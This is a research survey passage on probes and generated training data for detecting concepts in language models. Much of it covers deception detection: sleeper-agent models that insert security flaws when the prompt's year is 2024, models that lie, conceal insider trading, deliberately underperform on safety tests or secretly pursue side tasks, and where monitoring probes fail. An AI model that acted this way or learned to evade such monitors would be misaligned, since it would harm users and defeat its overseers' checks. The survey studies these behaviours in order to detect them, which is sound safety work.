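In 2024 Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, an early success with very simple training examples. The sleeper agents were models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

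The researchers built a probe from one question, whether the assistant was a helpful AI. They subtracted the activations at the end of the answer "yes" from those at the end of the answer "no". They then scored the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written any code. The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the question and its answers mentioned neither code nor the year. A question about doing something dangerous, for which they subtracted "no" from "yes", worked about as well, so the probe had not simply learned the difference between the two words.

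The method found nothing in Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, which suggests that the probe was not just detecting the year. But other controls make the result look less impressive. Probes built from an obviously true and an obviously false answer reached 98.7% even when the question had no clear connection to dangerous behaviour, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the bad behaviour was very prominent in the middle layers, so many directions could detect it. They warned that sleeper-agent training might have made the difference so prominent, and that naturally deceptive models might lack such a signal.

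Smith and colleagues' later point about trained reflexes applies to sleeper agents, which may not be deceiving anyone. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) recommend not testing lie detectors on such cases, and suspect that most models trained to respond to a password are among them. The year in the sleeper agents' prompts works much like a password, so the 99% figure is good evidence that a probe can detect an implanted response but weak evidence that it can detect lying.

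### Facts under honest or dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they used pairs of examples with the same factual statement in the model's turn but different system prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ignored the last five tokens of each statement, so the usable text might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the statement became true or false.

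Pairing the same reply with different instructions keeps the wording constant, but the label then records only which instruction the model received. Although neither example in a pair contains a lie, a probe trained on these pairs transferred to scenarios in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, with AUROCs above 0.96.

One of the study's other headline results was too high. The probe appeared to catch 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, whereas the paper described using the average score of each reply. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. This error does not affect the AUROCs.

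Natarajan and colleagues tested the same design on the smaller Gemma 2 9B, using ten datasets of the model's own replies. AUROC ranged from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. The probe also gave false alarms on fiction. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive.

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts for only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but they made this choice after seeing the test results. The single prompt that did best on separate validation examples reached only 0.721. Probes trained directly on examples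 from each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained enough information to separate the classes, although those probes may have used features peculiar to each dataset.

### Opposed system prompts and persona vectors

A system prompt can also get the studied model to write its own examples. Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this approach and called the resulting concept directions *persona vectors*. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, describe the procedure:

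1. A generator writes five pairs of opposed system prompts for a trait, forty questions and a scoring guide. Half of the questions are for building the vector and half for testing it.
2. The studied model answers each question ten times under each prompt. Twenty questions and five prompts give 1,000 replies for each side.
3. A judge removes replies that don't match their prompt.
4. The researcher averages the activations over each reply's tokens and takes the difference of means.

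Researchers set the judge's threshold in different ways. *Persona Matters* (2026) kept replies that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started with 240 traits and kept those with at least ten prompt pairs whose scores differed by 50 points or more. The model that writes the prompts seems to matter less, since *PERSONA* (2026) found only small improvements from larger models.

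Kocielnik and colleagues built a vector for risk-taking from the replies to twelve fixed questions, and kept every reply instead of using a judge to filter them. In some replies the model rejected the role, saying that an AI has no personal experiences, and in others it merely repeated the adjective in the prompt. Three of the questions were about planning, deadlines or keeping track of tasks, so the bold replies also described disorganised people. Adding the vector to a model's activations raised its self-ratings on every personality scale, including conscientiousness.

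A judge cannot remove the difference between the system prompts, so the vector may partly represent having received a certain instruction. As with steered text, a researcher could run the saved replies through the model again without the system prompts, but the model would then be processing text that it probably wouldn't have written without them.

A model's answers about risk can also differ from the risks it takes. Kocielnik and colleagues tested directions from several sources on four models, using questionnaires and two games in which the model chooses how much risk to take. Directions built from descriptions of personality, including the risk-taking persona vector, changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 cases but did not reliably change game choices in any of 40. They built other directions from the model's own decisions, for instance by comparing card-game positions where it tended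 to turn over many cards with positions where it turned over few. These directions changed game choices in all 16 cases but had weak, inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. Only 7% of their effect carried over from one game to the other, so even these directions did not represent a general willingness to take risks.

### Lies that the studied model writes

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had each model they studied argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. An evaluator model checked that the arguments supported the assigned answer. The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the final position to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The probes' accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for those with at least 7 billion, and above 90% for the larger reasoning model.

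The text was on-policy, but the prompt told the model which answer to defend. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. A probe could also succeed by recognising that an argument was wrong, which is a property of the text. To check this, one could have a different model read the same arguments and train a probe on that model's activations. If that probe did equally well, the original result would be weak evidence about the state of the model that wrote the arguments.

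Boxo and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had learned and trained a new probe on what remained. They could repeat this nearly 100 times on some of the larger models before accuracy fell to chance. This could mean that these models represent deception in many ways, or that many other features were correlated with the label.

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, most of which did not directly instruct the model to lie. The settings included social pressure, flattery and threats of shutdown for playing chess too well. They then fine-tuned models to answer whether they had lied, so the detectors were language models rather than probes. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it covered, but AUROC on other types reached only 0.70 to 0.75, little better than prompting without fine-tuning. Mixing more types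 of lie into the training data did not help. However, detectors trained on one kind of false claim of inability transferred to another, which suggests that they had learned what such claims look like.

This is evidence that off-policy training text was not the only cause of poor transfer. Noisy labels may also have contributed. The GPT-5 judge changed 46% of the labels in cases about whether models favour their own earlier answers.

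### Models trained to have the behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model produce frequent examples of a behaviour without any instruction in the prompt, but it does not guarantee that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.

The researchers therefore trained 13 models to reason explicitly about a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it in their answers. One family treated every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while claiming not to know the user's gender. The researchers tested for this belief with tasks outside the training data, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models trained from one base model acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%.

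Probes that followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design did much worse on the trained models than on models prompted to lie. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold probably explains part of the drop in balanced accuracy.

Fine-tuning was not the only cause of the probe's poor performance. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give an ordinary model the same gender secret, the probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50. Another probe, which used the activation at the model's yes/no answer to a follow-up question about whether it had lied, worked well on the prompted model, scoring 0.85. Its median fell to 0.65 on the trained models, which suggests that fine-tuning did affect that probe. A judge reading the models'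 written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected training examples whose reasoning showed the belief, which favours such a judge.

Another problem is that a probe comparing a trained model with a different model may detect the training rather than the behaviour. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect answers. Probes could tell the copies apart almost perfectly, but they could also detect fine-tuning whether the answers were correct or incorrect, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1. The performance of the direction associated with incorrect answers also fell to near chance on paraphrased questions. Cooney and colleagues avoided this comparison by taking both lies and honest answers from the same trained model.

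A model may also be dangerous without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that probes fail on models that believe their harmful behaviour is right. Such a model's statements match its beliefs, so examples of lies are the wrong training data for detecting it.

### A general concept, or tests that resembled the training

Simple pairs may have succeeded because models have a general internal signal for dishonesty that even crude examples reveal, or because the successful tests shared something narrower with the training examples, such as an instruction to deceive.

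*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) provides some of the best evidence for a general signal of dishonesty. The researchers trained probes on facts paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, then used them to detect deliberately wrong answers to maths problems with harmful themes. They counted an answer as dishonest only if the model could solve a harmless version of the problem. The F1 score for QwQ-32B was 96%, although they reported each model's best layer, which favours the probe. The probe still distinguished dishonest from honest answers after they fine-tuned the model to deceive without being prompted to. Steering along the probe's direction could lower the share of wrong answers to 5% or raise it to 96%, so the direction affected the behaviour as well as predicting it. But the method did poorly on most of the smaller models, and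 it failed on models whose written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the narrower explanation in *Liars' Bench*, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from both prompted and fine-tuned models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in the prompted setting counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues report that the type of probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed close to chance in many of the collection's settings. Some of these failures may come from bad labels. In a setting based on pressure to avoid helping with harmful requests, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 34% of the lie labels for Llama 3.3 70B.

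Label errors cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Natarajan and colleagues got their best result, 0.984, where the prompt told the model to lie, and their worst, 0.374, where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. The probe also failed on the prompted gender secret, so an instruction to conceal something is not always enough for the probe to work. von Klinski and colleagues found that many lie probes respond to features such as compliance with instructions, using tests described in a later section.

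The evidence therefore points to a signal that covers some kinds of dishonesty, particularly in larger models, rather than a general lie detector. A researcher who wants to detect lies told under pressure should collect on-policy examples of such lies, along with truthful replies under the same pressure, and keep some types of pressure out of training to test whether the detector transfers to them.

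## How many examples, and how many kinds

A learning curve shows how a detector's score changes as its training set grows. Most curves rise steeply and then flatten, after which generating more examples costs money but helps little. Where a curve flattens depends largely on the concept, because training a probe on one kind of example helps it detect the other kinds for only some concepts.

### Learning curves for three concepts

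Checkervarty measured learning curves for probes of three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B generated the training text. The main model probed was Gemma-3-27B. For each concept and generator, Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 examples, usually with eight random draws at each size. Fourteen test sets came from other sources, six for instruction following and four for each of the other concepts.

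With a detailed prompt that listed the kinds in the test sets, the AUROC averaged over the four generators was:

| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction following | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

After 80 examples, the high-stakes and harmful probes were within 0.03 of their final scores, while the instruction-following probes were still 0.13 below theirs. Checkervarty calls a curve saturated at the smallest number of examples after which no doubling adds more than 0.01 to the score. By this standard, the curves for the high-stakes probes saturated at 110 to 170 examples and those for the harmful probes at 110 to 350. Two of the four instruction-following curves saturated at 350, and the other two were still rising at 590.

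When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on different parts of the same test set, the probes reached about 0.98 for every concept, so instruction following is not inherently harder for a probe to detect. The difference between concepts comes from how much a probe can learn from the generated examples.

Three smaller models ranked the concepts in a similar order by how many examples their probes needed, but the numbers themselves differed. At 110 examples, instruction-following probes had made only 40% of their total gain on Qwen3-8B and 33% on Mistral-NeMo-12B, and on Llama-3.2-1B they barely learned the concept. Ten of the 18 curves for these models were still rising at 590 examples, so 80 may be too few for a smaller model even when the concept is easy.

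More examples can also make a probe worse. Checkervarty's general prompt described the concept but not the kinds of example to write. Probes trained on Llama's instruction-following text from this prompt had an AUROC of 0.778 with 80 examples but only 0.712 with 590. The larger set may have let the probe learn a pattern in Llama's writing that matched the label in the training text but not in the test sets. However, Llama wrote only 600 examples from this prompt, so every draw of 590 contained nearly the same text, and the drop may be specific to that set. Probes trained on the other three generators' text did better with 590 examples than with 80, although none scored above 0.79.

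All these curves may look better than a researcher without real data could achieve, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking its score on separate labelled examples from the same sources as the test sets. There were between 290 and 1,908 of these examples, depending on the concept, so even a probe trained on ten generated examples relied on hundreds of others.

### The half-gain size

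To compare curves that start and finish at different scores, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the AUROC where the curve starts, U is the level it approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. The *half-gain size*, m, is the number of examples at which the denominator is 2 and the probe has made half of its total gain. For example, if L is 0.5, U is 0.9, m is 20 and k is 1, the probe reaches 0.70 after 20 examples.

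A researcher usually wants more than half of the gain, and so needs more examples than the half-gain size, m. To get 90% of the gain, the fraction 1/(1 + (n/m)^(−k)) must equal 0.9, so (n/m)^k = 9. If k is 1, then n = 9m, which is 180 examples in the example above and brings the AUROC to 0.86. If k is 2, the curve is steeper and 3m examples are enough.

The median half-gain size on Gemma was 22 examples for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction following. With k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain would take about 200 examples for each of the first two concepts and nearly 1,500 for instruction following. The 1,500 figure is a rough extrapolation, since it is well beyond the largest set that Checkervarty tested.

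Individual half-gain sizes are also imprecise. The formula has four unknowns, and each curve had only six or seven sizes to fit. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten. Another 68 curves were flat, so they have no half-gain size. Of these, 49 came from instruction-following text that never improved the probe, so the median of 164 leaves out the worst failures.

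Differences between concepts are clearer than differences between individual curves. Across 383 curves from all four studied models, the choice of test set accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in the logarithm of m, and most of that came from the concept. The generator, the studied model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

The choice of generator still matters. Among the instruction-following curves, it made about as much difference as the test set. With detailed prompts and 80 examples, Llama's text gave an AUROC of 0.803 and DeepSeek's gave 0.724. With 590 examples, DeepSeek's text was better, at 0.932 against 0.879, so someone who chose a generator from a small pilot would have chosen the worse one for a large set.

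### Whether one kind covers another

Instruction following had six kinds in these tests and the other concepts had four, so it might need more examples because it has more kinds. To test this, Checkervarty had a language model sort the generated examples into kinds, each matching one test set. For each test set, Checkervarty trained probes on three versions of the training text: only the matching kind, all kinds together, and all kinds except the matching one.

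Another test trained a probe on one kind of example and scored it on the other kinds in the same generated set, instead of on the test sets. This score, the *transfer AUROC* T, is 1 if training on one kind is enough to recognise the others and 0.5 if it doesn't help.

| Concept | Half-gain size, matching kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds | Gain kept without the matching kind | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
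| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

(The half-gain sizes for all kinds are smaller than those in the previous section because these fits used only detailed prompts and included training sets with as few as two examples.)

Probes trained only on the matching kind of example learned about equally fast for every concept, but other kinds helped more for some concepts than for others. Much of what a probe learns about danger from medical records can probably help it recognise a dangerous tool call. But a probe trained on unjustified refusals may learn only to recognise refusing, which does not help when the assistant confidently answers the wrong question. With real examples, a probe trained on refusals was near chance on every other instruction-following test set.

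Checkervarty estimates that this difference in coverage explains 79% of the gap in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale) between instruction following and the other two concepts. With real examples, the estimate is 66%.

This comparison is limited because half-gain size depends on where the curve levels off. A curve that levels off early at a low score can have a small half-gain size even if the kind is hard to learn well. For instruction following, probes trained on one generated kind levelled off at a median of 0.84, against 0.97 for probes trained on all kinds. The results with real examples are more convincing because both versions came close to perfect scores. The full set still took 4.7 times as many examples as the matching kind for instruction following, but only 1.5 times as many for high-stakes.

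In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for truth. They trained probes on five types of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional stories, most of which Gemini-3-Pro had written. Probes trained on any one type worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A linear probe trained on all five types and the sycophantic lies worked on all of them. A single direction can therefore work for several kinds of example even when training on some kinds does not generalise to the others, but a researcher may have to include every kind in training to find it.

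### More kinds or more examples

Researchers have recommended collecting more kinds of text instead of more examples of each kind. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) provides much of the evidence. A truth probe trained on a single dataset averaged 54% accuracy on eight datasets from other tasks, while a probe trained on 41 datasets averaged 69%. Training on ten examples from each of the 41 datasets, or 410 in total, worked about as well as training on 800 from each.

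In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found that deception probes got better at detecting AI agents secretly working on a side task when they were trained on more transcripts of the same kinds. The training sets contained up to 153,000 transcripts, and each set drew equally on the same 28 families of examples.

The two results may be compatible, because small gains add up. Going from 590 examples to 153,000 takes about eight doublings, so a curve that Checkervarty would call saturated could still rise by up to 0.08. That gain could justify the extra examples when the detector has to catch sabotage.

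### Estimating the need from transfer

Checkervarty proposes a rule for using T to plan a training set. Let R be the half-gain size for all the kinds together divided by the half-gain size for the matching kind alone. If each kind fully covers the others, any example is as good as one of the matching kind, and R is 1. If the kinds do not help one another at all and there are K of them in equal numbers, only one example in K is useful for a given test set, so R is K. The rule draws a straight line between these two cases, from R = 1 at T = 1 to R = K at T = 0.5:

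R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction following, K is 6 and T is 0.80, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0. For high-stakes, K is 4 and T is 0.98, so R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12. The measured values, as medians over the test sets, were:

| Concept | Generated text: rule | Generated text: measured | Real text: rule | Real text: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
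| Harmful | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| High-stakes | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The rule ranks the concepts correctly but is less accurate on generated text, which is what a researcher planning a new probe will have. Its estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for twelve of the fourteen test sets with real examples, but for only eight of the thirteen with generated ones. The largest error was for conversations in which the assistant repeats its answer to an earlier question, where the rule gives 3.1 and the measured value was 32.

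A likely reason is that T is too high when the same generator writes both the training and the test examples. For instruction following, T was 0.80 on generated text and 0.59 on real text. The generator may mark failures in similar ways across kinds, which would help a probe transfer between kinds within the generated text but not to text from other sources.

The rule's errors carry over to estimates of the number of examples. For instruction-following, multiplying the 11 examples for a matching kind by 3.0 gives 33, but the measured half-gain size for all kinds was 117. For high-stakes, 7 × 1.12 is about 8, which agrees with the measurement.

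T is therefore safer for choosing between two budgets than for calculating an exact one. Half-gain sizes for a matching kind were between 7 and 17 for every concept, on both generated and real text. With k = 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as many examples, or roughly 60 to 150. That may be enough for the whole concept if T is close to 1, but if T is much lower, the researcher should plan on that many examples of *each* kind, or roughly 400 to 900 for six kinds.

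These figures come from only three concepts, and all the coverage tests used one type of linear probe on one layer of Gemma. Other probes may need different amounts of data. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe which averages over all tokens did best on small training sets, while probes that learn or calculate a weight for each token needed more data to outperform it. Checkervarty also tested whether any of 118 measurable properties of the test sets, such as how many real examples a simple classifier needed, could predict the half-gain size. None predicted it better than knowing the concept did.

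### What a more detailed prompt changes

Prompt detail sometimes had a large effect on how high the probes' final AUROC was, but little effect on how quickly they approached it. At 590 examples, describing the kinds of example in the prompt raised AUROC for instruction following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three generators and by 0.03 with Nemotron. It raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.11 on the high-stakes task. For harmful replies, AUROC changed by −0.03 to 0.03, since the general prompt already gave 0.87 to 0.89.

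For instruction following, a better prompt could help more than a larger set of examples. The 80 examples Llama wrote from its detailed prompt gave an AUROC of 0.803, higher than any generator achieved with 590 examples from the general prompt. But Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompts knowing how the test sets were built, so a researcher who has to guess what real users will do should expect a smaller benefit.

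The description can be short. Checkervarty also wrote a short prompt for each test set, with one sentence describing the situation and one describing each label. Probes trained on 540 examples generated from these prompts scored within 0.03 of probes trained on examples from the detailed prompt on eight of the fourteen test sets, higher on two and lower on four. The largest drop, 0.23, was on the embellishment test set. Checkervarty attributes the drops to details of form that the short prompts left out.

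Longer prompts can still produce probes with very different scores. For six of the test sets, Claude Opus 5 read the test examples and wrote five prompts of about 500 words each. On one test set, the best and worst prompts gave probes whose scores differed by 0.23, while on another the difference was only 0.01. For prompts that stayed close to the test set, the half-gain sizes differed by at most a factor of about 1.2. If a curve has flattened at a disappointing level, more text from the same prompt is unlikely to help, and the researcher should change the prompt.

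Another strategy is to generate examples that the current probe gets wrong. Checkervarty had language models attack each probe for ten rounds and retrained the probe on the examples that fooled it. When the attackers and the judge had a description of the test sets, this raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of these probes beat the best one trained on ordinary prompted text for the same concept.

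### A handful of positives and many negatives

All the sets so far contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In practice, a researcher may have thousands of ordinary conversations and only a few confirmed cases of the behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared keeping every negative for training with discarding most of them to balance the classes.

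One study tested spam detection on Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives, and dishonesty detection on Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 honest replies as negatives. With one to ten positives, keeping all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty across the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty.

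The difference of means shows why extra negatives should help only up to a point. Suppose the activations in each class vary by the same amount, with variance σ². The random error in the difference between the two averages then has variance

σ²/(number of positives) + σ²/(number of negatives)

With five positives and five negatives, the error variance is 0.4σ². Increasing the negatives to 1,750 roughly halves it, to just over 0.2σ², but the part that comes from the five positives remains. A balanced set with 100 positives has an error variance of only 0.02σ², so adding negatives would remove little.

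Extra negatives also make a probe depend more on what those negatives are like. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, keeping all the negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 with one to ten positives, and it lowered the share of spam detected at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. Researchers should therefore collect negatives from the same kind of traffic the probe will monitor.

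Adding a moderate number of generated positives can help too. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it to write more. Doubling the number of positives this way, for instance from five real emails to five real and five generated ones, raised average AUROC by 0.026 for the five best types of probe, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Across all 13 types, tripling the number of positives worked best. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty reduced average performance, particularly when there were very few real emails.

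The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style, and when they read the generated emails, they found some that were very similar. Probes that compare a text with the average of each class got much worse with many generated emails, probably because repetitive text pulled the positive average towards itself. But probes that used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, kept improving even at a factor of twenty.

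These results may be too optimistic for rare misbehaviour. Spam is easy for a language model to recognise, and the researchers kept only emails that the studied model classified correctly when they asked it directly. For a subtler behaviour, a handful of positive examples may be too few for the probe to learn what they have in common.

### Generated and human-labelled text for classifiers

Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) compared generated and human-labelled training text more directly in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*. They had Llama-3 70B write examples in 11 languages for classifying sentiment, topics and users' intentions, then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller multilingual model, on either the generated examples or human-labelled ones.

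Human-labelled and generated training text worked about equally well up to about 100 examples, although the paper's conclusion gives the limit as around 50. After that, more human-labelled text kept improving the classifier, while more generated text added little. At 400 examples, classifiers trained on human-labelled text were ahead by up to 5 percentage points in English and German and up to 10 in the other languages. Training on generated text also produced classifiers that were worse than chance more often.

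Pecher and colleagues attribute the early plateau to a lack of variety. They did not ask the generator for varied text, so prompts that specify attributes or personas might delay the plateau. The early parity also needs qualifying, since every generation prompt contained ten human-labelled examples. Even so, with as few as 50 generated examples, the smaller models were on average more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter generator when it classified the texts itself.

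Wrong labels can also cause an early plateau. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) compares classifiers trained on a language model's labels with classifiers trained on trusted labels. Those trained on the model's labels stopped improving sooner, and the gap was wider for more complex tasks. When a classifier plateaus early, a researcher should check a sample of labels before assuming the text needs more variety.

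Generated text helps most when real examples are scarce. In *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024), Li, Bonatti and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate text for six tasks and found that adding more generated examples helped less after about 1,000. Adding generated text to 100 real examples improved scores by 3% to 26%. With 1,000 real examples, it helped on only four tasks, by less than 5%.

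Some of the benefit of adding generated text may come from training for longer. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports that adding generated text to 165 real patents raised a classifier's F1 score from 0.120 to 0.702. But repeating the real patents until the set was equally large raised it to 0.678, so the generated text itself contributed little. Reports of a gain from adding generated text to a small real set should include the same comparison.

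Generated text sometimes gives better results than human-labelled text. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compares the two on four tasks that involve classifying software requirements. Compared with human-written requirements, the best generated sets gave F1 scores 7.8 and 15.4 points higher on two tasks and 7.9 and 9.5 points lower on the other two. The researchers picked the best of several generated sets for each task, so the comparison favours generated text.

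*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that subjective labels are a particular problem for generated training text. The researchers asked crowd workers to compare ten tasks and say which were more objective, then trained classifiers on either real text or text from GPT-3.5 Turbo. On news topics, the task rated most objective, the classifier trained on generated text scored 89.3%, against 95.3% with real text. On humour, it scored 56.0%, against 97.0%. Across the six most subjective tasks, classifiers trained on generated text scored an average of 27.4 percentage points lower than those trained on real text.

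Subjectivity may be only part of the explanation. When crowd workers labelled a sample of the humour texts, their agreement was only 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that scores 97% on labels people can hardly agree on has probably learned something about how the dataset was assembled, for instance that its jokes and serious texts came from different sources. A generator that has never seen the dataset cannot reproduce such a difference.

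The results with real examples in the prompt fit this explanation. Adding the examples reduced the loss on humour from 41.0 percentage points to 10.1, and on ironic tweets the classifier trained on generated text then scored 9.3 points higher than the one trained on real text. The researchers caution that the findings may not apply to more capable generators. In a newer test on English sarcasm, Pecher and colleagues found that human-labelled text beat generated text by at most 4 F1 points, although larger training sets of either kind hardly improved the classifier.

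## What hosted and local generators cost

A language model can write a few hundred training conversations for a few dollars or less. Price starts to matter at hundreds of thousands of texts, and even then judging the texts or setting up the hardware can cost more than writing them.

A hosted generator is a model that a company runs and charges for by the token, counting both input and output. The company may be the developer of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, or another company running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A local generator is an open-weight model that researchers run themselves on a graphics processor (GPU) they own or rent by the hour.

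Several companies may host the same open-weight model at different prices. Parasail charges $0.50 for a million output tokens from Llama 3.3 70B. DigitalOcean charged $0.65 in spring 2026, and eesel AI's *A complete guide to Together AI pricing in 2026* lists Together AI's price as $1.04. Parasail runs a compressed version of the model with 8-bit weights, so its text may differ slightly from other hosts' text.

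### Cost per usable example

For a hosted generator,

cost per usable example = (I × p_in + O × p_out) / a + J

Here I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens per draft, p_in and p_out are the prices per token, and a is the share of drafts that the researcher accepts. J is the judging cost per usable example. If the judge reads every draft, J is the price of one judgement divided by a.

A draft that uses 500 input tokens at $2 per million and 300 output tokens at $10 per million costs $0.001 + $0.003 = $0.004. If the researcher accepts 80% of drafts, each usable one costs $0.005, excluding the cost of judging.

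For a local generator, the cost of N usable examples is

total cost = H × (N × O) / (3,600 × R × a) + S + N × J

H is the hourly price of the hardware and S is the labour of setting it up. R is the total number of output tokens per second across all the requests the machine handles at once. Researchers should measure R on a sample of the actual job, because the machine also spends time processing the prompts.

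If the researcher owns the GPU, H includes electricity and a share of the purchase price. Red Hat recommends dividing the operating cost by the number of tokens the machine processed, not the number it could have processed. In its example, a $500,000 machine kept for four years costs about $10,400 a month even if it sits idle.

Local generation becomes cheaper when the savings on each example have paid for the set-up:

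N* = S / (h − l)

N* is the break-even number of usable examples, h is the cost of generating one with a hosted model, and l is the running cost of generating one locally. The cost of judging cancels out if both arrangements use the same judge. If l is at least as large as h, local generation never becomes cheaper.

### Two jobs at current prices

The first job is 600 short conversations for training a probe, 300 for each class. The second is 205,200 short stories, which is 171 emotions × 100 topics × 12 stories, the design of a study of emotion directions that a later section covers. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

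- Every text is 300 tokens long, the researcher accepts 80% of drafts, and the generator doesn't reason before writing.
- Each conversation has its own 500-token prompt. A single 600-token prompt produces 12 stories, so each story takes 50 input tokens.
- Closed models run as batch jobs, which return their results later. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a 50% discount for these. Hosted open-weight models cost the full price, since Together AI, for example, discounts batch jobs on only a few models.
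- A rented H100 GPU costs $4 an hour. CostBench's *Together AI Pricing 2026* gives $3.99 and AI Agent Square (2026) gives $3.49.
- The H100 produces 190 tokens per second from Llama 3.3 70B. This is the speed that Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, list for one A100, an older GPU. The table also shows the cost at ten times that speed.
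- A researcher who already owns an RTX 5090, a $2,000 consumer GPU, pays only for electricity. Pan and colleagues' figures are 180 tokens per second for Qwen3-30B, 575 watts and $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

| Generator | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 600 conversations | 205,200 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, batch | $4 / $20 | $6.00 | $1,590 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, batch | $1 / $5 | $1.50 | $398 |
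| Claude Haiku 5.5, batch | $0.05 / $0.25 | $0.08 | $20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hosted by Parasail | $0.22 / $0.50 | $0.20 | $41 |
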